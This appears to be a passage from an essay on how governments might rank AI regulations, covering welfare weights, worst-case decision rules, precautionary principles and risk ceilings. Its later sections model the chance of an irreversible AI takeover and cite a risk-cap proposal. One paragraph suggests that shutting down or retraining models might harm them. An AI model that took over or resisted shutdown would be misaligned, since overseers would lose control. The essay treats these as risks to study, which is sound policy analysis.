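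The same change reverses the order of the four options. Suppose again that a licence delays AI by three months and a pause by a year, and ignore any gain in consumption. Each year of delay means losing 0.75 percent of the population, or about 86 in the example's units.

| Who counts | Audits | Licence | Pause | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 45.5 | 89 | 63 | Licence |
| The living and 100 times as many future people | 4,600 | 11,600 | 16,200 | Pause |

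If there are 100 future people for every living person, the pause ranks first, ahead of the licence, once each future person has 0.6 percent of the weight of a living person. Discounting welfare at 5 percent a year gives less weight than that to anyone born more than about 106 years from now.

This result depends on the pause being safer than the licence. If development moved abroad and the pause left a higher risk, counting more future people would strengthen the case against the pause. The total view favours whichever option makes extinction least likely, which may not be the slowest one.

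### Whether a government may decide this in a calculation

Leaving future people out of the analysis does not avoid the question, because it gives them a weight of zero. One compromise is to count them only to the extent that the living would pay to protect them. This is consistent with the rest of cost-benefit analysis, but it measures how generous the living are rather than how much future people matter. The living also have a conflict of interest when a policy would lengthen their own lives and future people would bear much of the loss.

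Häggström argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without informed consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes too far, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered a related complaint by saying that analysing a choice is separate from deciding who should make it. A patient, for example, can use advice about surgery and still have the final say. He also expects the real decision to come from processes far from morally ideal.

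Bostrom's distinction is sound, but an official who picks a weight for future people does more than advise. In the example, raising the weight from zero to 1 percent changes the recommended policy, and few voters would notice such a number in an appendix. Officials could instead publish the ranking for several weights, note that it changes at 0.6 percent, and let elected politicians defend the weight they choose. Even a vote of everyone alive would leave out the people whose existence depends on the result.

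## Harms whose value people dispute

People who agree on the chance of a catastrophe and on whose lives count could still rank the AI rules differently because they disagree about other harms, which the four-option example has so far left out. For instance, a licence might give a few companies a lasting hold on the market, and a pause might save jobs for a year.

### What people disagree about

Some disputes are about how large a harm is. Everyone accepts that losing a job to AI hurts a person who needs the wage. But Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that work also gives people a daily structure, social contact, status and bargaining power. An analyst who counts only lost pay may therefore greatly underestimate the harm. Researchers can narrow this dispute by studying people who lost their work but kept their income.

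Other disputes are about whether something is a harm at all. Suppose AI systems took over most decisions in companies and governments, and everyone became richer and healthier. Some people would see nothing wrong with that. Others think people lose something valuable when they stop governing themselves, however good the results.

People also disagree about how bad concentrated power is. Ruan cites work that treats unaccountable power over machine learning as domination. Being at someone's mercy can seem bad even if that person never abuses that power, but an analyst who cares only about abuse would count just the expected damage from it. People may also disagree about which policy concentrates power, since a licence could protect the companies that hold one, while having no new rule could let a single developer become dominant.

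Nobody knows whether an AI system could have experiences that matter to it, and people disagree about how much weight such experiences would deserve. If they deserve any, a rule that makes developers shut down or retrain suspicious models might harm the models. Willingness to pay can't measure this harm, because an AI system has no money of its own and its developer shaped the preferences it expresses. Ruan does not assume that current systems are conscious, but accepts that good evidence of sentience would change whose welfare counts.

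People may also agree that a harm is serious but deny that money can make up for it. A citizen who would never sell her vote might still skip an election to visit a sick friend. She objects to selling her vote, but she need not think it infinitely valuable. Giving it an enormous price would misrepresent her view, because protecting votes would then come before every other use of public money. Ruan suggests that people can trade most goods against one another, but that no gain elsewhere compensates for pushing someone below certain critical thresholds, which amounts to setting a hard limit rather than a price.

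### When a policy changes what people would pay

Willingness to pay depends on people's incomes and tastes, and AI could change both. Scitovsky found in 1941 that adopting a policy and reversing it can both pass the compensation test. *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?* (Fleurbaey and Hammitt, 2024) shows how easily this happens, even when two people have the same preferences and swap places.

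Suppose Ann earns 40 a year and has 10 free hours a day, while Bob earns 100 and has 8. Both judge a life by multiplying income by free hours, so Ann's life scores 400 and Bob's 800. An AI policy would swap their jobs.

| Decision | Winner would pay | Loser would need | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the policy | Ann, 50 | Bob, 40 | 10 |
| Repeal it later | Bob, 50 | Ann, 40 | 10 |

If Ann paid 50 out of her new salary, she would have 50 left and 8 free hours, which would bring her back to 400. Bob would need another 40 on top of his new salary of 40 to get back to 800. The policy therefore passes by 10. Once they have swapped jobs, repealing it also passes by 10, so a government relying on these sums could adopt and repeal the policy forever and record a gain each time.

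The problem is that whoever is about to become rich can offer more money. Scitovsky suggested a stricter test, which values the change from both the old situation and the new one. Fleurbaey and Hammitt show that this test prevents loops between two situations but not among three. Giving each person a fixed weight doesn't prevent loops either, so they conclude that the weights must change with people's circumstances. Adding up well-being directly also avoids loops in this example, because the total is 1,200 no matter who has which job.

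A fall in income can also make a harm look smaller. A worker who earns 60 might pay 25 a year to keep the friendships and status that come with her job. If AI replaces her and her income falls to 20, she can't offer 25 to get them back. A survey that asks what she would pay after the change would find a smaller loss, even though she has lost income as well as friendships and status.

Changes in taste can also reverse a ranking. Suppose people would pay 3 today to keep AI companions rare, but after ten years of using them would pay 5 to keep them. A ban would then raise welfare if judged by today's preferences but lower it if judged by the later ones. The later users know more about what companions are like, but the companies selling them have had ten years to make them hard to give up. Ruan warns that AI may become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. If so, high willingness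 to pay would be weak evidence that people were better off.

Lohmann (1997), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, objects that the method assumes fixed preferences and uses a single measure for things nobody has experience comparing. The objection seems strong for the loss of human control, since no one has lived in a society run by machines. It is weaker for lost work, because many people have been unemployed.

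### Whose gains count for more

An unweighted sum of what people are willing to pay favours those who can afford to pay more. Adler (2017), in *A Better Calculus for Regulators*, proposes that agencies use a social welfare function instead. This ranks policies using a measure of how well each person's life would go under each one. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's well-being, while a prioritarian one gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off.

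In his worked example, a rule cuts everyone's risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000 and costs everyone the same amount. The population is divided into 25 equal groups, one for each combination of five ages and five income levels, and a person's well-being in a year is the logarithm of their income.

| Method | Highest cost per person at which the rule passes |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $48 |
| Prioritarian, moderate priority to the worse off | $59 |
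| Prioritarian, high priority | $78 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | $91 |

Cost-benefit analysis allows the highest cost because rich people would pay a lot for safety, which raises the average. Under this method, the same cut in risk is worth 17 times as much for a 40-year-old in the top income group as for one in the bottom group. Under the utilitarian function, it is worth about twice as much, because a year of life is somewhat better with more money. The utilitarian function also counts a $91 loss as worse for a poor person than for a rich one.

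The prioritarian limits are higher than the utilitarian one, probably because prioritarianism gives extra weight to saving people who would otherwise die young and so have less of a life than others. A rule that cost $70 per person would pass under cost-benefit analysis and under prioritarianism with high priority to the worse off, but fail under utilitarianism and under prioritarianism with lower priority. More concern for the worse off can therefore strengthen the case for a safety rule even when poor people have to help pay for it.

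A government can also keep cost-benefit analysis and multiply each person's gains and losses by a welfare weight. Fleurbaey and Hammitt explain that any such weight is the product of two numbers:

weight = social value of extra well-being × well-being from an extra dollar

The first number says how much society cares about improving this person's life, and the second how much a dollar improves it. Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, want analysts to use only the second, which they calculate as

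weight = (median income / person's income)^η

As before, η is the curvature of utility. A review of 158 studies gives a mean estimate of 1.61. At that value, an American household at the 10th percentile of income has a weight of about 7, and one at the 90th percentile has a weight of 0.22. Suppose a policy gives a lawyer at the 90th percentile $100 and costs a cleaner at the 25th percentile $90. The policy has a net gain of $10 before weighting but a net loss of about $204 after it.

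These weights can change which AI rule to choose. The next table uses a weight of 1 for the loss from a catastrophe and assumes that a single income group bears all the costs of the rules.

| Who pays | Weight | Audits | Licence | Pause | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 2.51 | 2.7 | about 0 | −16.1 | Audits |
| Median | 1 | 3.5 | 6 | 2 | Licence |
| 90th percentile | 0.22 | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.4 | Pause |

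The pause ranks above the licence once the people harmed by the delay are given a weight below 0.5. So it matters a great deal whether those people are mainly shareholders or people who would have used cheap AI doctors and tutors.

Acland and Greenberg regard their weights as a technical matter, because economists can estimate the value of an extra dollar from people's own choices. They consider any further priority for the poor a moral judgement that politicians and other accountable decision makers should make. They also object that such a priority hides information. One policy might give the rich 100 units of well-being and take 25 from the poor, while another takes 100 from the rich and gives the poor 75. If the poor count double, both policies score 50, although the first raises total well-being by 75 and the second lowers it by 25.

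Acland and Greenberg would rather report the effects on rich and poor separately and add a break-even weight. The policy that helps the rich passes if the poor count less than four times as much as the rich, and the one that helps the poor passes if they count more than 1.33 times as much. A minister can decide whether her own weight is above or below such a number without naming it exactly. But the method only compares a policy with the status quo, and Acland and Greenberg warn that it cannot consistently compare one new policy with another.

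Fleurbaey and Hammitt argue that all weights involve value judgements. Someone has to choose how to measure well-being across people, and giving no priority to the worse off is a controversial moral position. Acland and Greenberg also have to assume that rich and poor groups contain the same mix of people who are easy and hard to please, and they accept that nobody can test this.

Fleurbaey and Hammitt are right on this point, which also applies to unweighted sums because they give everybody a weight of 1. Equal weights would be easier to defend if taxes already distributed money as well as possible, but AI may change incomes faster than legislatures change taxes. The advice to show total well-being and its distribution separately is still good, because people who reject the analyst's values can then use the figures.

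### Fair risks and large disasters

Two policies with the same expected number of deaths can differ in how evenly they spread the risk and in how many people die together. Suppose one policy exposes 100 people to a 1 percent chance that all of them die, while another exposes each of them to an independent 1 percent chance of death. The expected number of deaths is one under both policies.

| Outcome | One shared risk | 100 independent risks |
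|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 99% | 37% |
| Exactly one person dies | 0% | 37% |
| Two or more people die | 1% (all 100) | 26% |

Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes would choose the independent risks, which are almost certain not to kill everyone. The two policies are equally fair beforehand, because each person's risk is 1 percent under both. The shared risk is more equal afterwards, because either everyone lives or everyone dies. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* treats the fairness of the process and the fairness of the resulting deaths as separate goals.

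Avoiding multiple deaths can conflict with sharing risk fairly beforehand when a government can move risk from one person to another. The 100 independent risks are far fairer than a policy that is certain to kill one particular person and spare the other 99, but they have a 26 percent chance of killing at least two people. Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) showed that the two goals conflict in general, because a planner who always prefers fairer risks must also prefer gambling with the number of deaths.

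*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* reports that most people showed catastrophe aversion when offered a choice of this kind. Later studies have found more evidence against such aversion than for it, so a government can't assume that the public shares it.

Keeney's proof assumes that one person's death does not make another's more or less likely. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) drops this assumption. In its example, one person has a 50 percent risk of dying and another has an independent risk of 25 percent, so the chance that both die is 12.5 percent. If a policy gives each of them a 37.5 percent risk and the risks stay independent, the chance that both die rises to about 14 percent. But if the policy also ensures that they never die together, it is both fairer and less catastrophic. If they always die together,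 the chance that both die is 37.5 percent.

This conflict could arise when developers test a dangerous AI system. A trial in one city puts more risk on its residents than on other people, but it may limit the number of deaths. A worldwide release spreads the risk more evenly but could harm everyone at once. Holding the trial in one city would not limit the possible deaths if a single copy of the system could cause extinction.

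The choice of method can also favour one side of the conflict. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012) compared the standard use of the value of a statistical life (VSL) with three social welfare functions on properties including fairness of risk and catastrophe aversion. They found that other methods can rank life-saving measures differently from the VSL.

### Ranking without settling the dispute

A government may be able to rank some options before it settles how bad a disputed harm is. Suppose the licence concentrates power in the companies that hold it, and people value this harm anywhere from 0 to 5. The other figures are the same as in the original example.

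| Value of the harm | Audits | Licence | Pause | No new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Whatever value people place on the concentration of power, audits rank above the pause, and the pause ranks above no new rule. The government can therefore reject both the pause and the option of no new rule. Only the licence's rank depends on how bad the concentration of power would be. The licence ranks first if the harm is equivalent to losing less than 2.5 percent of a year's output, second if it is between 2.5 and 4 percent, and third if it is above 4 percent. To choose between the licence and audits, politicians still have to decide whether the harm would exceed 2.5 percent.

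In *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the economist Amartya Sen (2000) recommends this kind of partial ranking. An analyst ranks the options under every admissible valuation, meaning every one that deserves to be taken seriously, and keeps only the intersection, which is the set of comparisons on which all the rankings agree. The remaining pairs stay unranked. People can then support the same policy for different reasons.

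Sen describes a trade-off between fixed formulas, which are easy to use, and looser methods that more people can accept. He wants officials to state their valuations openly, because the public may reasonably ask why they chose one project over another. But he concedes that some agreements last only as long as nobody spells out the reasons for them. In *The importance of incompleteness*, Sen (2018) argues more generally that theories of choice should allow for incomplete rankings. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) develop incomplete rankings for cases, such as pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

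A partial ranking can also accommodate people who refuse to assign any numerical value to the harm of concentrated power. If that harm may be larger than every possible benefit, the licence can't be ranked against any other option, but audits still rank above both the pause and no new rule.

The method is less useful when people disagree about several things. If they also put the loss from a catastrophe anywhere between 500 and 2,000, the pause is better than audits at 2,000 but worse than having no new rule at 500. The only ranking that still holds under every valuation is that audits are better than no new rule. The result therefore depends heavily on who decides which valuations to allow. Someone who dislikes a conclusion can block it by defending an extreme value, and an official who likes it can dismiss inconvenient values as unreasonable.

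### A simulation with different weights

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, tested how much the choice of AI policies depends on what policymakers value. They studied political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism caused by generative AI in the media. Members of the public had suggested measures against each harm, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. There were 31 measures against political manipulation alone, which allow more than 2 billion combinations. Each package received a score:

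score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public priority

To estimate harm reduction, the researchers had a language model rewrite short stories about each harm as if the measures were in force. A model then judged how severe and widespread the harm was in each version, using prompts the researchers had adjusted so that its judgments would match human ratings. The four researchers rated the costs themselves, and members of the public rated how much they wanted each measure. A genetic algorithm searched for high-scoring packages of measures by repeatedly combining and altering the better ones.

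| Weights | Average number of measures | Fall in severity on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Harm reduction only | 11 | 1.76 |
| Harm reduction and public priority, half each | 7 | 1.73 |
| Half on harm reduction, a quarter on each of the others | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm reduction and cost, half each | 3 | 1.67 |
| Half on cost, a quarter on each of the others | 2 | 1.42 |
| Half on public priority, a quarter on each of the others | 2 | 1.19 |
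| Equal weights | 1 | 1.28 |

Depending on the weights, the typical package has between one and eleven measures. The weights affect harm much less, since it falls nearly as far with three measures as with eleven. When cost had no weight, two thirds of the runs produced a package with at least one measure that the researchers considered legally or technically unworkable, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts. Barnett and colleagues recommend excluding such measures before the search begins.

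Part of the difference in length comes from the scoring method. Each measure adds to the total cost, but public priority is an average, so adding a less popular measure lowers it. Giving weight to either cost or public priority therefore favours short packages. The algorithm can also find different packages in different runs with the same weights, so the weights do not explain all the variation.

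The ratings are weak evidence about real harm because they measure how bad a story seems. In the researchers' earlier data, people rating the same story hardly agreed. The model did better on a test set with more raters, where its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.62 to 0.79. The study did not cover catastrophes, and a five-point severity scale would be far too coarse to compare them with ordinary harms. Barnett and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and expect policymakers to examine any package before using it.

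Sen's method would yield no recommendation for countering political manipulation in this study, because no measure was chosen under every set of weights. The most frequently chosen measure, which would require technology companies to disclose how they collect and use data, appeared in 69 percent of the final packages and was the only one chosen under equal weights. When harm reduction had no weight, the algorithm chose only a cheaper measure.

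## Decision rules that limit or replace the welfare ranking

A government that can't settle the probability of a catastrophe, or agree on how bad one would be, can use a decision rule that needs less information than a welfare ranking. Some rules compare only each option's worst possible outcome. Others forbid options that are too dangerous and leave the government to choose among the rest. These rules can select very different options. In the four-option example, one worst-case approach selects a pause and another selects the option of no new rule.

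### Maximin

Maximin chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. Suppose an analyst knows only that each true probability of catastrophe is between one tenth of the original figure and ten times that figure. Each total in the table is an option's cost plus its expected loss from a catastrophe, so a lower total is better.

| Option | Probabilities × 0.1 | Original | Probabilities × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
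| No new rule | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Audits | 2.1 | 16.5 | 160.5 |
| Licence | 5 | 14 | 104 |
| Pause | 12.6 | 18 | 72 |

Every option does worst when the probabilities are ten times higher. The pause has the lowest total in that column, so maximin selects it.

A stricter version of maximin ranks options by their worst possible outcome, regardless of its probability. A catastrophe remains possible under all four options, so each option's worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 plus the cost of the rule. The total is 1,000 with no new rule, 1,000.5 with audits, 1,004 with the licence and 1,012 with the pause. Having no new rule therefore ranks first, because it adds no cost to the loss from the catastrophe. It would still rank first if the pause cut the probability of catastrophe to one in a billion.

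Applying maximin to expected losses gives more sensible advice, but the advice depends entirely on the upper limit set for the probabilities, which is about the hardest number to defend under deep uncertainty. If the probabilities could be at most 1.5 times the original figures, the worst-case expected loss would be 19 for the licence and 21 for the pause, and maximin would select the licence. The two options tie when the limit is twice the original figures.

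Maximin can also reject an option with a much better best case because its worst case is slightly worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that yields 7 in the good case and 6 in the bad case with one that yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first, which yields 1 more in the bad case but 8 less in the good case.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret in a given case is the gap between its result and the best result any available option would have achieved in that case. Regret therefore includes benefits lost through caution as well as harms that another option would have avoided.

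| Option | Regret, probabilities × 0.1 | Regret, probabilities × 10 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 0 | 128 | 128 |
| Audits | 0.1 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| Licence | 3 | 32 | 32 |
| Pause | 10.6 | 0 | 10.6 |

Minimax regret also selects the pause, whose largest regret is 10.6, the loss if the protection turns out not to be needed. The two rules disagree when the range of probabilities is narrower. If the probabilities could be at most three times the original figures, maximin would still select the pause, because its worst-case loss would be 30, compared with 34 for the licence. Minimax regret would select the licence, because its largest regret would be only 4.

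They can also disagree about a precaution that might not work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

| Choice | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
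|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favours doing nothing because its worst outcome, −12, is better than the worst outcome of adding the chemical, −17. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret as a guide to precaution because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo. The same choice arises with an expensive AI safety rule that might fail.

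Another defect of minimax regret is that adding a losing option can change which option wins, which never happens in a welfare ranking. Suppose the upper limit is four times the original probabilities. The largest regret is 8 for the licence and 10.6 for the pause, so the licence wins. A strict international ban that costs 26 and would lower the original probability to 0.1 percent is then added. Its largest regret is 24.1, so it loses. But the ban does so well in the high case that the licence's regret there rises to 14, and the pause wins.

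### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome, was reasonable only in special circumstances, and Stephen Gardiner later built a precautionary principle on Rawls's conditions. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) recounts Gardiner's example of a choice between two gambles. The first ends in either winning $100 or being shot, and the second in either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew nothing about the odds would do well to choose the second gamble.

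Gardiner would use maximin when reliable probabilities are unavailable, people care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes. He also requires the threats to be realistic. Hopster, who writes about precaution under climate uncertainty, says this requirement is the one point on which all scholars of the subject seem to agree.

Advanced AI fits most of these conditions, but people may care a great deal about what they would gain from it. If AI brought the tenfold rise in consumption from the earlier example, with utility curvature of 2, a year's delay would add 45 to the losses and three months' delay would add 11. In the high case, total losses would be 115 under the licence and 117 under the pause, so the maximin choice would switch to the licence. The licence would have a much larger advantage under minimax regret, with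 a largest regret of 14 compared with 56 for the pause.

None of the four options guarantees an acceptable minimum either. A government that orders a pause still faces a 6 percent chance of catastrophe in the high case, whereas the cautious gambler in Gardiner's example gets a slap on the wrist at worst.

Sunstein considers the objection that maximin is trivial if caution means giving up almost nothing and doubtful if it means giving up a lot. He notes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Economists have long objected that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection because refusing a gamble with a tiny chance of ruin shows extreme risk aversion only if the person knows that the chance is tiny.

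Others deny that unknown probabilities exist, arguing that people's choices reveal the odds they are acting on. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, but this does not show that they know the odds. The objection he takes most seriously is that complete ignorance is rare, because regulators can often at least place a risk within a range, such as 1 to 5 percent. If the range is that narrow, break-even analysis may be enough.

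He suggests applying a rough cost-benefit test to maximin itself. Regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Banning a technology makes little sense if it could bring in $2 billion a year and would lose $10 million at worst. In the original four-option example, choosing the pause over the licence loses 7.6 if the probabilities are low and gains 32 if they are high, so the pause looks like reasonable insurance.

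This test is more sensible than maximin, but it requires valuing the outcomes again. It also has to allow for other dangers. Sunstein asks readers to imagine a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. Pausing ten technologies at a cost of 12 each would use up more than a year's output.

One reason to concentrate on bad outcomes is a dislike of unknown probabilities. Another is the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) contrasts the two and defends the second. On this view, bad outcomes can have extra weight without having all of it. That can be enough to support the pause, which ranked first in the four-option example once the high case had a weight of just over 19 percent.

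### Precautionary principles

International agreements refer to a precautionary principle more often than to maximin. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998, written by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, says that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof.

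Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts weaker versions of the precautionary principle as sensible but objects that stronger versions give no direction, because precautions have risks too. A pause on AI development might move it to a less careful country or delay a defence against the next pandemic. If the principle forbids any choice that could lead to disaster, it may forbid both releasing a new model and pausing development.

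The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated a precautionary principle that removes any option with a chance, however small, of an outcome below a set level. In the four-option example, every option leaves some chance of catastrophe, so his rule would remove all of them, including doing nothing.

Daniel Steel answers the objection by requiring consistency. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would have a government choose a safety target and then the weakest standard of evidence at which the principle does not forbid the precautions it recommends. The government should then take the cheapest precaution that passes. Suppose the target is to prevent any event that kills a tenth of the population. If a story about how this could happen is enough evidence, the principle forbids both a release and a pause. If testers must have observed a dangerous ability, the principle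 may forbid only the release.

This is a good reply to the claim that precaution always contradicts itself. It is less helpful when the evidence is equally strong on both sides, because any standard will then rule out both choices or neither. The safety target also needs a justification, which Steel's procedure doesn't provide because it starts after someone has chosen the target.

Putting the burden of proof on developers would have practical effects even without agreement on a general principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics often assume that developers would have to prove with certainty that a product is safe, but the usual proposal requires proof only up to some threshold. *Taking control* (2023) proposed an international regime requiring companies building powerful AI systems to show that their models kept extinction risk below an acceptable level. Such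 a requirement gives developers a reason to look for dangers, which they may prefer not to know about if their models are presumed safe until someone proves otherwise.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, proposes a narrower principle that calls for precautions against worst cases only when the outcome could be catastrophic. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when costs come now and benefits much later, and some probabilities are unknown. The first two are mistakes that a careful welfare ranking would also correct. Only the third gives a government a reason to use something other than expected value. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) treats irreversible harm separately and recommends paying to keep open the option of preventing it later, which is the reasoning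 behind quasi-option value.

Dangers that nobody has thought of are harder to account for. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) adds a weighted leftover state for everything the analyst could not list. Under minimax regret, the safe option wins if the weighted regret of taking the risk in the leftover state exceeds the largest weighted regret of being safe in the listed states. Suppose the listed states have a weight of 1 and the largest regret from pausing is 10.6. If an unlisted danger could make going ahead worse than pausing by up to 200, and the leftover state has a weight of 0.1, the weighted regret of going ahead is 20. This exceeds 10.6, so pausing wins. The method still requires the analyst to estimate how bad an unimagined danger could be.

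There are so many versions of precaution that *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, denies that any one rule or formula can capture it. The different results in the four-option example support that view. A government that calls a policy precautionary should therefore say which rule it used and what it assumed about the worst case.

### Risk ceilings

A risk ceiling forbids any option whose probability of catastrophe exceeds a stated level, whatever its benefits. In the four-option example, suppose the ceiling is 1 percent and the government chooses the cheapest option that complies.

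| Probabilities | Options that comply | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|
| × 0.1 | All four | No new rule |
| Original | Licence and pause | Licence |
| × 10 | None | None |

When every option exceeds the ceiling, the ceiling gives no basis for choosing between no new rule, with a 20 percent risk, and the pause, with a 6 percent risk. The law would need a fallback, such as choosing the option with the least risk.

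Applying a ceiling also requires knowing the probability that is in doubt. At the original figures, the licence's risk is exactly at the ceiling, so it complies, but it would fail if the true risk were 1.1 percent. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) finds the same weakness in proposals to protect AI systems whose probability of being sentient passes some threshold. Nobody can apply such a rule with confidence if they are unsure which side of the threshold a system is on.

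Choosing the cheapest option under the ceiling also ignores any benefit from going further below it. If the loss is 11,500, the pause ranks first on welfare, but the licence meets the ceiling and is cheaper. A better rule would use the ceiling to rule options out and then rank the rest by welfare.

### The AI Futures Project's proposal

The best-known proposal for a risk ceiling on AI comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Semafor. The proposal offers the US government four ways to slow the most advanced development. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. Another would set minimum shares of computing power, perhaps 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish. A third would let companies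 automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

The group's preferred option, if a government could carry it out well, is a cap on the risk from each company, for example a 1 percent existential risk per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. Unlike a limit on computing power, the cap would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, or for shutting down a model that had misbehaved.

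The AI Futures Project bases its 1 percent figure on what the United States could achieve alone. It supposes that, at full speed, developers would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly every mental task, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A risk cap might lower that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies and 18 months, a 40 percent risk is a little under 1 percent per company per month. If slower development took 30 months, the same total risk would allow only about 0.6 percent per company per month.

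A monthly cap is far looser than the licence's ceiling in the four-option example, because that ceiling covers the whole period. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would together have about a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. The AI Futures Project itself calls the threshold enormously high and compares it with an American aviation standard, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1 percent monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour.

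The proposal also depends on assessors whose judgment is hard to check. The AI Futures Project warns that companies would press assessors for low estimates and that a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. An existing outside report on risks at AI companies gives no numerical probabilities.

### Can a government promise both safety and speed?

A cap on risk could delay development long enough for a rival country to take the lead. Gan therefore asks whether a government can promise both a cap and a limit on delay, so that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

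In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The monthly danger is

hazard = (danger from the current model + danger from advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where S is the company's stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. If H is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

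The numbers, including the 18 months at full speed, the 75 percent risk and the year of lead, come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates. Gan infers the productivity of safety research by treating the fall in risk from 75 to 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month each.

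Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the company would need to halve the hazard 5.8 times. Even if it put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, and the work would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months before the deadline. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

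That minimum leaves no computing power for building the models, but Gan's solution, called learn-then-replay, gets close to it. For the first year, the company puts everything into safety research and builds no stronger models. Its computing power quadruples that year, so it can repeat its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest goes to safety research, and each new level of capability arrives exactly a year late. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed.

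| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Value of five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | none |
| Learn-then-replay with all spare computing power in safety research | 69% of assumed | 8% | 13% |
| The same policy | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest learn-then-replay policy that keeps both promises | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

The 13 percent is an average over five years, but customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months. The cheapest policy spends only 7.5 months on learning and then serves customers while development resumes.

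The results depend on how long safety knowledge stays useful. If half of it became useless as models grew stronger, learn-then-replay would need research to be more productive than assumed, and learning later could be better. If research productivity also tripled along the way, it would be best to begin a year's pause after about nine months, which would leave a 27 percent risk instead of the 30 percent from pausing at once. But that pause would exceed Gan's ceiling whenever it began. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, putting all spare computing power into safety research would reduce five-year services by 43 percent.

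A lower estimate of the danger would not change the required productivity, because Gan sets the ceiling so that meeting it takes exactly the one-year lead at the assumed productivity. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent, the ceiling would fall in proportion.

If safety research achieved nothing, other ways of slowing development could make catastrophe more likely, because companies would spend more months running dangerous models without learning how to make them safer. Minimum shares of computing power would raise the chance by 5.4 percentage points, and making companies use older models for research would raise it by 16.8. Both rules keep to a known timetable however productive safety research is. A ceiling limits the danger instead, so the delay grows if research is less productive. Complying would take 25 months of delay at half the assumed productivity and 52 at a quarter.

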